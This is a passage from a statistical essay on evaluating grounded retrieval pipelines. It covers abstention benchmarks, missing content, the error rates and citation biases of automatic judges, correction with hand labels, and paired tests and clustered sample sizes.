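The instruction worked almost perfectly when the evidence was missing, and the models answered at most 1% of questions. When the evidence was misleading, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and dataset.

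The instruction also made the models withhold correct answers when the evidence was good. Of the 378 answers it turned into abstentions, about 205 had been wrong and 173 correct. Comparing each answer with the model's closed-book answer lost many more correct answers, discarding half of those the models had got right under the instruction. Setiawan also calculated the area under each risk–coverage curve, which is smaller when a model's most confident answers are the most reliable. The area was 0.434 with the instruction and about 0.45 with either closed-book check, so the checks made the models decline more often without improving their ranking of answers.

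Setiawan treats abstention as the only correct response to misleading evidence. This is a very demanding standard because the models had a closed-book accuracy of only 12.0% on these questions, and none of the other four passages contradicted the edited one. Under the instruction, 63% of the models' answers repeated the planted error, which made them false but grounded in the edited passage.

### Questions that no available source can answer

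According to Setiawan's summary, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models often hallucinate instead of abstaining when their evidence is insufficient. But the questions in that study all had answers, and a model might have learned some of them in training.

A later test, *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), tries to rule out that possibility. Its document collection comes from a wiki about the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025. The collection can answer 700 of the test's questions, and the other 300 are about features that the wiki documented only later. One of the 300 asks how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the wiki had no page on it until July 2025. A model abstains correctly if it says it lacks the information, but fails if it asserts that copper horse armor doesn't exist.

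The table gives averages for 27 models in 40 configurations, since the researchers ran some models both with and without extended reasoning.

| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention, unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Attempted, answerable questions | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy, answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

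One search improved all three figures, so the models were not just abstaining more often. They still failed to abstain on over 40% of the unanswerable questions, which agrees with the 2025 finding. Extra searches reduced correct abstention by ten points and barely improved accuracy. When asked about the Sulfur Cube, a newly added creature, GPT-OSS 120B abstained after one search. After more searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube and described that instead.

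The wording of the questions also affects how often models abstain. Each question begins with a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse toward a fence. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios for ten models, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, with almost no change in attempts at answerable questions. The scenarios tend to make the search return familiar but unhelpful pages. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, it returned a passage on which the scenario was based. A benchmark of questions without scenarios would therefore make pipelines look more cautious than they are in realistic use.

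These models could also use what they had learned in training. Thakur and colleagues tested a prompt that restricted models to the retrieved passage, using a sample of questions with one passage each. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, up from 5–19% under the original prompt. Many of the refusals of answerable questions were what the prompt required, because the search had found the right passage for only 46% of all answerable questions.

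The benchmark also provides a real example like the 100-question one, involving Trust-Align, a training method that teaches models to answer only from documents and otherwise abstain. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures. The original 3B model scored 49.1% on all 700 answerable questions and 43.2% on the 395 that the trained version declined, so it must have scored about 57% on the other 305.

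| | Original 3B | Trust-Align 3B | Original 7B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | 35.7% | 89.3% | 57.0% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy, all answerable questions | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |
| Accuracy, questions the model itself attempted | 50.3% | 52.2% | 60.5% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy, questions Trust-Align attempted | 57% | 52% | 65% | 57% |

Training seems to have made little difference to accuracy when each model is scored only on the questions it attempted. When the models are scored on the same questions, the original models did better by about five and eight points. Trust-Align trains models for a stricter task than the one in this benchmark, so the result shows how the method performs in a new setting.

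Part of an apparent training effect can come from the prompt. Abstain-R1, another model trained to abstain, reached 87.7% correct abstention with its own prompt template, compared with 35.7% for the original model without that template. The template alone raised the original model to 75.7%, which accounts for 40 of the 52 points gained.

### Content missing from the answers

Two pipelines with equal coverage can still differ in how much information they give the user. If someone asks how common side effects were in the invented trial, a pipeline that is only allowed to quote could return "The trial enrolled 240 patients" and "Twelve of the patients had side effects". Both quotations are accurate, but the user has to calculate the 5% rate.

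An answer can also be correct but omit something essential. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) labels legal answers separately for faithfulness to the evidence, correctness and completeness. In one example, the question is whether a court must excuse jurors who have seen pretrial publicity. "No" is correct but incomplete, because it omits that judges can usually deal with the prejudice through directions to the jury.

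Franzone and colleagues rank two answers by faithfulness first and use completeness only to break ties. An answer that omits a crucial exception can therefore beat a complete answer with one unsupported side remark. A lawyer might well prefer the complete answer, so evaluators should also report completeness separately.

Counting correct claims is a simple way to detect lost content. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports this count and the error rate for four models. The last column is estimated from the other two, assuming every claim is either correct or incorrect.

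| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |

GPT-5 Thinking gave about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims per response than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones. GPT-5 Main gave about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but 0.9 fewer correct ones. Both newer models have lower error rates, but for GPT-5 Main the drop in correct claims was larger than the drop in incorrect ones. These figures compare different models, so they don't measure the effect of a constraint, though the same table would be useful for any constrained pipeline and its baseline.

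The number of correct claims doesn't show whether an answer is useful, since a list of accurate quotations may score well and still leave the user to combine them. In an early study of the trade-off between usefulness and ease of checking, *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin had people judge outputs that ranged from direct quotation to free writing. People found the freer writing more useful, but it had fewer properly cited sentences and took longer to check. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the size of the trade-off may have changed too. We would still expect its direction, because a paraphrase that combines several sources saves the reader effort but is harder to match to any one of them.

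### Should a true but unsupported statement count as a failure?

One argument for counting a true but unsupported claim as a failure is that a reader of the report can't tell it from a false one, as with the claim about Norway in the trial example. Accepting such claims would also reward guessing. Without search, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, even though its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. Thakur and colleagues attribute this score to guesses based on older rules of the game. Setiawan also counts a correct answer as a failure if the model was given misleading evidence, because the benchmark tests whether a model detects bad evidence, not whether its answer is correct.

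The opposing argument is that users want information, and true information is useful whatever its source. Under the rule in Hintsanen's second test, GPT-4o without the instruction or the gate had a hallucination rate of 100%, regardless of how many of its answers were true. Readers who take "hallucination" to mean a false statement would badly misread that figure. The rule can also make a constraint look protective when it mostly removes true statements. In the engineering study, most of the frequent off-list names referred to real tools.

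If users are promised that a pipeline will answer from a particular set of documents, any unsupported claim breaks that promise, even if the claim is true, so the strict rule is right. Users of a general assistant are given no such promise. In both cases, the evaluator should check unsupported claims against outside sources and count the true and false ones separately, because a constraint that removes 20 unsupported claims helps users much more if 18 of them were false than if 18 were true.

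## Can automatic judges compare the two pipelines fairly?

An automatic judge can make two equally well-grounded pipelines look very different if it makes more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, on one than on the other. Large comparisons usually depend on such judges, because checking thousands of claims by hand takes too long. To compare the pipelines fairly, the evaluator has to know what mistakes the judge makes on each one and how often.

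### Kinds of judge

Entailment models, which decide whether a claim follows from a passage, are small and cheap to run. Many were trained on short sentence pairs, and they can process only a limited amount of text at once. Trained checkers, such as the commonly used MiniCheck, do the same job but were trained specifically to compare claims with documents. A prompted language model can follow detailed instructions, but it costs more to run, and its verdicts can change from one run to the next.

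Some evaluators instead score how similar a claim is to its evidence. The simplest method counts the words the two share, and BERTScore compares the meanings of the words numerically. A high similarity score doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim.

All these methods miss some unsupported claims and flag some supported ones. An accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, and usually combines results from both pipelines as well.

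### How unequal errors create a difference

Let *p* be the true share of unsupported claims in an arm. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of supported claims that it passes. The judge will then report

observed = Se·*p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*).

The first term counts the unsupported claims that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

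Suppose that 20% of claims are unsupported in both the constrained pipeline and the baseline, but the judge errs differently on each.

| | Constrained pipeline | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| True unsupported share | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Unsupported claims caught | 0.70 × 20% = 14% | 0.90 × 20% = 18% |
| False alarms | 0.05 × 80% = 4% | 0.15 × 80% = 12% |
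| Reported unsupported share | 18% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 86% |

The constraint seems to have cut unsupported claims by 40%, although it had no effect. Readers cannot detect the problem from the judge's average accuracy of 88%. Even the accuracies for the two arms differ by only four points, because the judge misses more unsupported claims in one arm and raises more false alarms in the other.

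If the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) were the same in both arms, it would shrink any true difference, multiplying it by Se + Sp − 1, but could not create a difference where none existed. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, for example, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.

Solving the formula for *p* gives the corrected rate:

*p* = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

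The corrected rate is (0.18 + 0.95 − 1)/0.65 = 0.20 for the constrained arm and (0.30 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75 = 0.20 for the baseline. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

The correction can enlarge the false difference if the evaluator uses one pair of error rates for both arms. With the averages from the example, 0.80 and 0.90, the corrected rates are 11% and 29%, and the false difference grows from 12 points to 17. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyzed this failure and found a real case. Two judges marked two language models' answers to biology exam questions, and both judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Correcting the results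 with shared error rates put the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each arm, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the other numbers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a *J* of 0.05 for judging whether code was correct, which multiplies every such error by 20.

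However, a judge can have the same *J* on both pipelines but different error rates. A sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 give the same *J* as 0.85 and 0.80, but at a true rate of 20%, the first pair produces a reported rate of 18% and the second 33%. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as *J*.

### From 0.90 on one dataset to 0.53 on another

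Judges may make different errors in each arm, partly because they are sensitive to the kind of text they read. Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic scorers on four datasets in which people had labeled whether the cited evidence supported a sentence from a generated answer. They compared the scorers by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

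The table shows four of the eight scorers and a prompted language model, Claude Opus 4.8, that the researchers tested on a smaller sample.

| Dataset | Average evidence | Shared words | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 103 words | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA | 321 words | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
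| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but little better than chance on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore showed the opposite pattern. Answer length alone doesn't explain the entailment model's results, because it was again the best of the eight on HAGRID, which also has long answers but uses short quotations as evidence. Long evidence may be part of the explanation, but within LFQA the model did only slightly worse on long passages than on short ones. Another entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, reached 0.72 on LFQA, so not all entailment models do badly there.

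The outputs of the two pipelines can differ as much as two datasets do. A constrained pipeline may write short claims beside short quotations, while the baseline writes long sentences that have to be checked against whole passages. An entailment model like this one might then work well on the constrained pipeline's output and fail on the baseline's. Ding and colleagues show that a good result on one kind of text can't be assumed to hold for another, but they did not test whether such failures reverse the ranking of complete pipelines.

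Even equal AUROCs would not guarantee a fair comparison. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores separate supported from unsupported claims within one dataset, without any cut-off. To count unsupported claims, an evaluator has to pick a cut-off. If scores generally run higher for one pipeline, the same cut-off will miss more unsupported claims there and raise more false alarms in the other.

The prompted model avoided the worst failures but cost about 100 times as much, and 72 of its 480 answers contained no usable score. Leaving out claims without a verdict can bias a comparison if those claims are harder than the rest or more common in one arm, so evaluators should report how many there are in each arm.

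Adding a second language model as a check doesn't solve the problem, because two models can make the same mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labeled 160 of the claims, they agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.83) but much less with the human labels (κ ≈ 0.47).

### Citations and formatting that give the arm away

A judge can treat the two arms differently even when the pipeline labels are hidden. Constrained answers often contain source titles, numbered markers and quotations that the baseline lacks. If a judge counts these features as evidence of support, it will miss more unsupported claims in the constrained arm, as in the 20% example.

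In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured how much automatic judges favor answers that display sources, using 200 pairs of answers to general questions. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one also displayed source labels or blocks of evidence, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Adding only source names had one of the strongest effects, and extra length alone could not explain the preference.

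Telling the judges to ignore citations removed the preference but also led them to call ties when one answer was better. In another 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step in the reasoning or evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete, uncited answer in 91 of these pairs. Under strict instructions to ignore presentation, the judges stopped choosing the worse answer but often called a tie. When a separate model call removed the citations before judging, the judges chose the better answer in 96.5–100% of cases.

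These judges compared whole answers. A judge given one claim and one passage at a time has less formatting to react to, so the effect may be smaller, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

An answer's length and stated source can also sway judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four judges favored longer answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most favored answers labeled as an expert's work, followed by those labeled as a human's and then those labeled as a language model's. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the label, so reading the explanations is a poor way to look for bias.

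Blinding means hiding from the judge which arm produced a claim. An evaluator can do several things:

- use the citation markers to fetch the right passages, then delete the markers before judging;
- put claims from both arms into the same plain format;
- mix the arms together in random order;
- leave out the names of models, prompts and pipelines.

The rewriting step used to blind the judge can change a claim, for example by dropping "may", so someone has to compare a sample of the rewritten claims with the originals. Blinding also can't remove differences that come from the content, such as longer sentences or longer evidence. It makes the judge less likely to err more often on one pipeline than the other, but the evaluator still has to measure the judge's error rate on each.

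### An advantage created by cutting the evidence short

A defect in how evidence reaches the judge can also affect only one arm. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared two ways of answering questions about 24 research papers. One was a RAG pipeline that searched the papers once for each question. In the other, an agent browsed linked wiki pages that a model had written from the papers. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the same 13 questions in both arms. Cochran registered the hypotheses and scoring rules in advance and hid the systems' names from the judges.

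GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each of the 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria. The two judges ranked the answers similarly on "inter-paper mapping", meaning whether an answer connects findings from at least two papers. Their rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On "groundedness", meaning whether claims trace back to the sources, the correlation was 0.04.

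| Judge | Average groundedness, RAG | Average groundedness, wiki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.00 | 6.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.15 | 9.69 |

With only one judge, the winner would therefore have depended on which judge the evaluator chose. On one question, GPT-5.4 gave RAG 9 and the wiki 6, while Gemini gave RAG 4 and the wiki 10. Cochran suggests that concrete definitions lead to better agreement, but four criteria are too few to establish this, and the criteria also differed in other ways.

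Cochran later added a more concrete test that was not in the registered plan. A model split the answers into claims, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited passages supported each one. In the first results, the wiki seemed far better, with 40.2% of cited claims supported, compared with 18.9% for RAG. Cochran proposed that this was because the wiki stored evidence in a form that was easy to turn into claims.

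The actual cause was a line in the scoring script that cut every passage to its first 1,500 characters. RAG's passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki's about 430, so the limit affected 128 of RAG's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's 241. The result reversed when the script used full passages.

| Share of cited claims supported | RAG | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, passages cut | 18.9% | 40.2% |
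| GPT-5.4, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| First annotator | 78% | 78% |
| Second annotator | 78% | 86% |

Two annotators had exposed the error when they labeled 50 claims from each arm using the full passages. They agreed with each other on 94 of the 100 claims, but the original scorer agreed with one of them on only 54 and with the other on 50. Repeating the scoring would not have revealed the problem, because a second run with the passages still cut left the rates much the same, though it changed 19 of RAG's 132 verdicts.

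The corrected scorer agreed with the annotators on 69 and 65 claims, still short of the 70% minimum Cochran had set. In nearly all the disagreements, the annotators rated a claim supported and the scorer rated it partly supported. The scorer also seems to have been stricter on the wiki. Its share of supported claims was 37 to 45 points below the annotators' for the wiki and 24 points below for RAG, although samples of 50 make these gaps uncertain. So the corrected scorer's apparent advantage for RAG is no more reliable than the original advantage for the wiki. The human labels don't establish a difference in either direction, and Cochran withdrew both the original finding and its explanation.

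The annotators didn't know that the study compared two systems, but they could have sorted 97% of the claims correctly by arm from passage length alone. The wiki's claims were also checked against wiki pages, not the original papers, so a claim that repeated an error the model had introduced when writing a page would count as supported.

Limits on the judge's input are easy to overlook. Ding and colleagues gave their prompted model at most 1,500 characters of evidence, less than the average LFQA passage. An evaluator can avoid Cochran's error by counting how many claims in each pipeline were judged on truncated evidence.

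### When two judges report different rates

Even with the same claims and evidence, the reported rate of unsupported claims can depend mainly on the judge. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarizes Reddit comments. They checked 2,000 claims from its answers against the quoted comments, other comments listed as sources, and similar comments from the retrieved discussions. A version of MiniCheck classified 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while GPT-4o mini classified 11.0% as unsupported.

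Both judges flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. MiniCheck therefore also flagged most of the claims that GPT-4o mini flagged. The judges agreed moderately on whether quoted comments supported a claim (κ = 0.42), but hardly better than chance on comments that the tool had retrieved and not shown (κ = 0.09). The true rate could fall outside the range of 8.7% to 31.1%, since both judges can miss the same claim or flag the same supported one. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat neither judge's rate as a precise estimate.

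MiniCheck's published accuracy isn't enough to calculate the true rate from the reported one. On a standard benchmark, its sensitivity and specificity average 77.4%. If both were 77.4% for the Reddit claims, a reported rate of 28.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 11%. If sensitivity were 67.4% and specificity 87.4%, which gives the same average, the true rate would be about 30%.

The two judges agreed more closely on the pattern across subjects than on the rates. Financial questions had the highest unsupported share under both, at 37.5% and 13.5%. A comparison between pipelines might also hold under either judge, but only if each judge makes much the same errors on both pipelines. Using MiniCheck on one pipeline and GPT-4o mini on the other could produce an 18-point gap even if the pipelines were identical.

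Judges can also differ in the kind of mistake they tend to make. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the numbers in AI agents' research papers about their own experiments could be traced to the right result in the agents' files. People labeled 211 of these numerical claims and found 158 traceable and 53 not. Of those 53, 47 were real numbers from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation reported as an average.

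Searching for the number anywhere in the files can't catch these errors, so the researchers wrote a deterministic checker, a program that always gives the same verdict for the same input. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files, then tests whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. For example, it accepted "half-chain entropy rises … to 0.8749 bits" because one file listed 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not accept a reported error of 0.1000, although that number appeared 24 times in the files, because the best match was a configuration setting.

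| Method | Accepted, of 53 untraceable claims | Accepted, of 158 traceable claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 50 (94%) | 158 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 (36%) | 95% |
| Deterministic checker | 7 (13%) | 78 (49%) |

Claude Opus 5.5 was given the same labeling guide and the same three candidate entries as the annotators. It accepted nearly all the traceable claims, but also more than a third of the untraceable ones. The checker accepted far fewer untraceable claims but rejected about half of the traceable ones.

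At these error rates, if 20% of a paper's numbers were untraceable, the language model would report about 17% and the checker about 58%. The checker's estimate would be far too high because it fails to certify many traceable claims. Of the 126 labeled claims it did not certify, 80 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend treating certification as strong evidence that a claim is traceable, and having a person review the claims the checker does not certify. Among claims not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

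The benchmark that supplied the papers used its own judge, GPT-6 Astra, to grade whole papers for integrity. OpenAI, which made the judge, had also built two of the nine agents, and these two passed most often. When the researchers regraded 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5, the groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) ranked in the same order, but twice as many papers passed. Each judge was highly consistent with itself, so running either one repeatedly would not have predicted the disagreement between them.

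### Correcting the comparison with hand labels

The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample from each arm:

1. Draw a random sample of claims from each arm, covering many questions.
2. Have two people label each claim with the full evidence in view and, as far as possible, without knowing the arm.
3. Run the judge on the same claims, and calculate sensitivity and specificity for each arm separately.
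4. Correct each arm's reported rate with that arm's own error rates.
5. Carry the uncertainty in the reported rates and in the error rates through to the final difference.

If a sample over-represents some claims, the evaluator has to give those claims less weight when estimating error rates for each arm. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether their program worked equally well for different agents and found that it accepted 50% of the traceable claims from one OpenAI agent and 49% from all the others. But they had deliberately drawn about 40% of the sample from accepted claims, whichever agent wrote the paper, which pushes the two figures together even if the program's true performance differs.

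For the last step, an approximate formula shows where the uncertainty comes from:

Var(*p*) ≈ [Var(observed) + *p*²·Var(Se) + (1 − *p*)²·Var(Sp)] / *J*².

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard error. Suppose in the 20% example the judge scores 1,000 claims from each arm, and people label another 200 from each. About 40 of those 200 will be unsupported, and only those 40 can be used to estimate sensitivity. The figures in the table hold if claims are independent and the sample reproduces the true rates exactly.

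| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12 points | 8 to 16 |
| Judge, corrected separately for each arm | 0 points | −10 to 10 |
| Hand labels alone | 0 points | −8 to 8 |
| Hand labels, adjusted using the judge | 0 points | −6 to 6 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true answer. Correcting for the judge's errors removes the bias, but the resulting interval is wider than the one from comparing the 200 hand labels from each arm. The correction uses those labels only to estimate the judge's errors and ignores their direct evidence about the share of unsupported claims.

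The last row uses both kinds of information. In a method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, the corrected rate is

hand-labeled rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the labeled sample),

where λ is a weight chosen to minimize the variance. If the labeled sample happens to contain too few problematic claims, the judge will usually report a lower rate for it than for the large sample, and the formula raises the estimate accordingly. In Fiedler's simulations, this method remained much more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor or erred differently on the two models.

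Claims from the same answer tend to fail together, so real intervals are usually wider than those in the table. A bootstrap can account for this. The evaluator repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement, keeping all of each question's claims together, and recalculates the corrected difference each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The evaluator must also redraw the labeled claims, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the error rates.

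*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied a version of this correction to peer reviews of scientific papers. A judge decided whether points raised by different reviewers were similar. In a labeled sample, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew their 82 papers and both error rates 10,000 times, applying the correction each time. However, the labeled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs. An evaluator who labels only the constrained pipeline's claims has to make the same assumption about the baseline's claims.

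If the judge's error rates are similar in both arms, the evaluator can reuse them in later tests of similar pipelines with the same judge, which saves labeling. A change to the output format, evidence length or judge's prompt is a good reason to label a new sample.

Human labels also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these distort the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity. If an annotator wrongly accepts an unsupported claim that the judge flags, the judge's correct verdict counts as a false alarm. In the study of misattributed numbers, the first annotator relabeled 20 claims without seeing the earlier labels and changed 3 verdicts on whether a number was traceable. Having two people label the same claims shows how common such mistakes are, and calculating their agreement for each arm shows whether one is also harder for people to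 judge.

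## How many questions are needed, and how is the difference tested?

Two equally well-grounded pipelines will rarely get the same score on a limited set of questions, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Before attributing a difference to the constraint, an evaluator has to estimate how large a difference chance could produce.

The estimate depends on which questions the result should apply to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a company cares only about 60 standard questions, only variation between runs adds uncertainty. If those 60 represent thousands that customers might ask, the choice of questions also adds uncertainty and widens the interval. Most comparisons of pipelines should apply to new questions,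 so the calculations below treat the questions as a sample.

### The same questions in both arms

If two arms answer different questions, one of them may get an easier set. Giving both the same questions removes this source of error. Let *a* and *b* be the two arms' scores on a question. With *n* questions, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2·Cov(*a*, *b*)] / *n*.

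The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two pipelines tend to fail on the same questions and zero when they answer separate random samples. Suppose both pipelines answer the same 200 questions, and an answer fails if it contains an unsupported claim.

| | Constrained pipeline passes | Constrained pipeline fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 132 | 8 |
| Baseline fails | 24 | 36 |

The baseline fails on 30% of questions and the constrained pipeline on 22%, a difference of 8 points. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval from −0.6 to 16.6, which includes zero. The paired formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from 2.6 to 13.4. Matching that precision with a different set of questions for each pipeline would take about 500 questions per set.

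For yes-or-no outcomes like these, the usual significance test is McNemar's. It ignores the 168 questions on which both pipelines passed or both failed, because they don't favor either one. If the constraint made no difference, the other 32 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is

(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8.0,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.005. When few questions separate the arms, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which here gives 0.007. In Fasolino's faulty "clean" baseline, the split was 14 to 1. If those pairs were independent, the exact *p* is about 0.001, so the reviewer was right to doubt that chance explained it.

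The intervals above use a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation fails completely when an arm has no failures. With Hintsanen's instruction to abstain, GPT-4o produced no hallucinations on 50 questions, so the normal interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single rates, runs from 0% to 7.1%.

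### Claims and repeated runs are not independent

A model that misreads a document may make several false claims in one answer, and a prompt that confuses it once will probably confuse it again. Ten claims from one answer, or ten runs of one prompt, therefore provide less information than ten unrelated ones. If each group has *m* members and the correlation within groups is ρ, the variance of the average grows by the design effect,

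1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. For example, 100 answers with ten claims each yield 1,000 claims. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 1,000 claims provide about as much information as 357 independent claims.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured ρ on two benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. When ρ is 0.74, a test of 100 problems made from ten templates gives about as much information as 13 independent problems.

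Questions written from the same document may also form a group. In the clinical guideline study, for instance, the 222 questions came from 74 subsections, three from each. An evaluator who wants the result to apply to other guidelines should treat the subsections, or even the four guidelines, as the groups.

A cluster bootstrap handles such groups without an estimate of ρ. It resamples whole questions, as in the correction for judge errors. Each question drawn has to keep its claims and runs from both arms to preserve the pairing.

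*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because each question appears in several wordings. The method needs a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu bootstrapped tests built from ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With a single repository, the intervals never contained it, because there was nothing to resample. In such cases, Qiu recommends estimating ρ from a pilot study or earlier results and widening the interval accordingly.

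### Online-CADCOM's 144 answers

In the engineering-tool study, each model answered 48 prompts three times under each set of constraints, giving 144 answers. Menxhiqi and Marinova treated these as separate observations in their tests and bootstrap intervals. The table below shows how the effective sample size depends on ρ when *m* = 3. The last column adjusts one of their results, the fall from 5.3% for GPT-4.1 to 3.3% for GPT-5.2 under all three constraints, for which they report *p* = 0.013.

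| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate *p* for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 120 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 51 | 0.14 |

The higher value of ρ is probably closer to the truth. The standard deviation between runs of the same prompt was below 2 points under all three constraints. The published interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.6% to 12.5%, implies a standard deviation of roughly 12 points across all 144 answers. These figures suggest that ρ is about 1 − 2²/12² = 0.97, so the 144 answers provide about as much information as 49 independent ones. The interval should then be nearly 7 points wide instead of 4.

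Forty-eight prompts are plenty to establish the main result, a fall from about two thirds to 7%. The two-point improvement between OpenAI's models is much less certain, although a test that paired the two models' answers by prompt might be somewhat more precise.

### Variation between runs at fixed settings

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with identical settings. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union. One cause is the way providers process requests in batches.

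*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses true-or-false questions to show that lowering the temperature can also be counterproductive. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always picks its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. This eliminates the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero, repeating the runs can no longer reduce it.

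Averaging several runs at the normal temperature is more effective. If each arm answers every question *K* times, the variance of the difference is

(*V*<sub>questions</sub> + *V*<sub>runs</sub>/*K*) / *n*,

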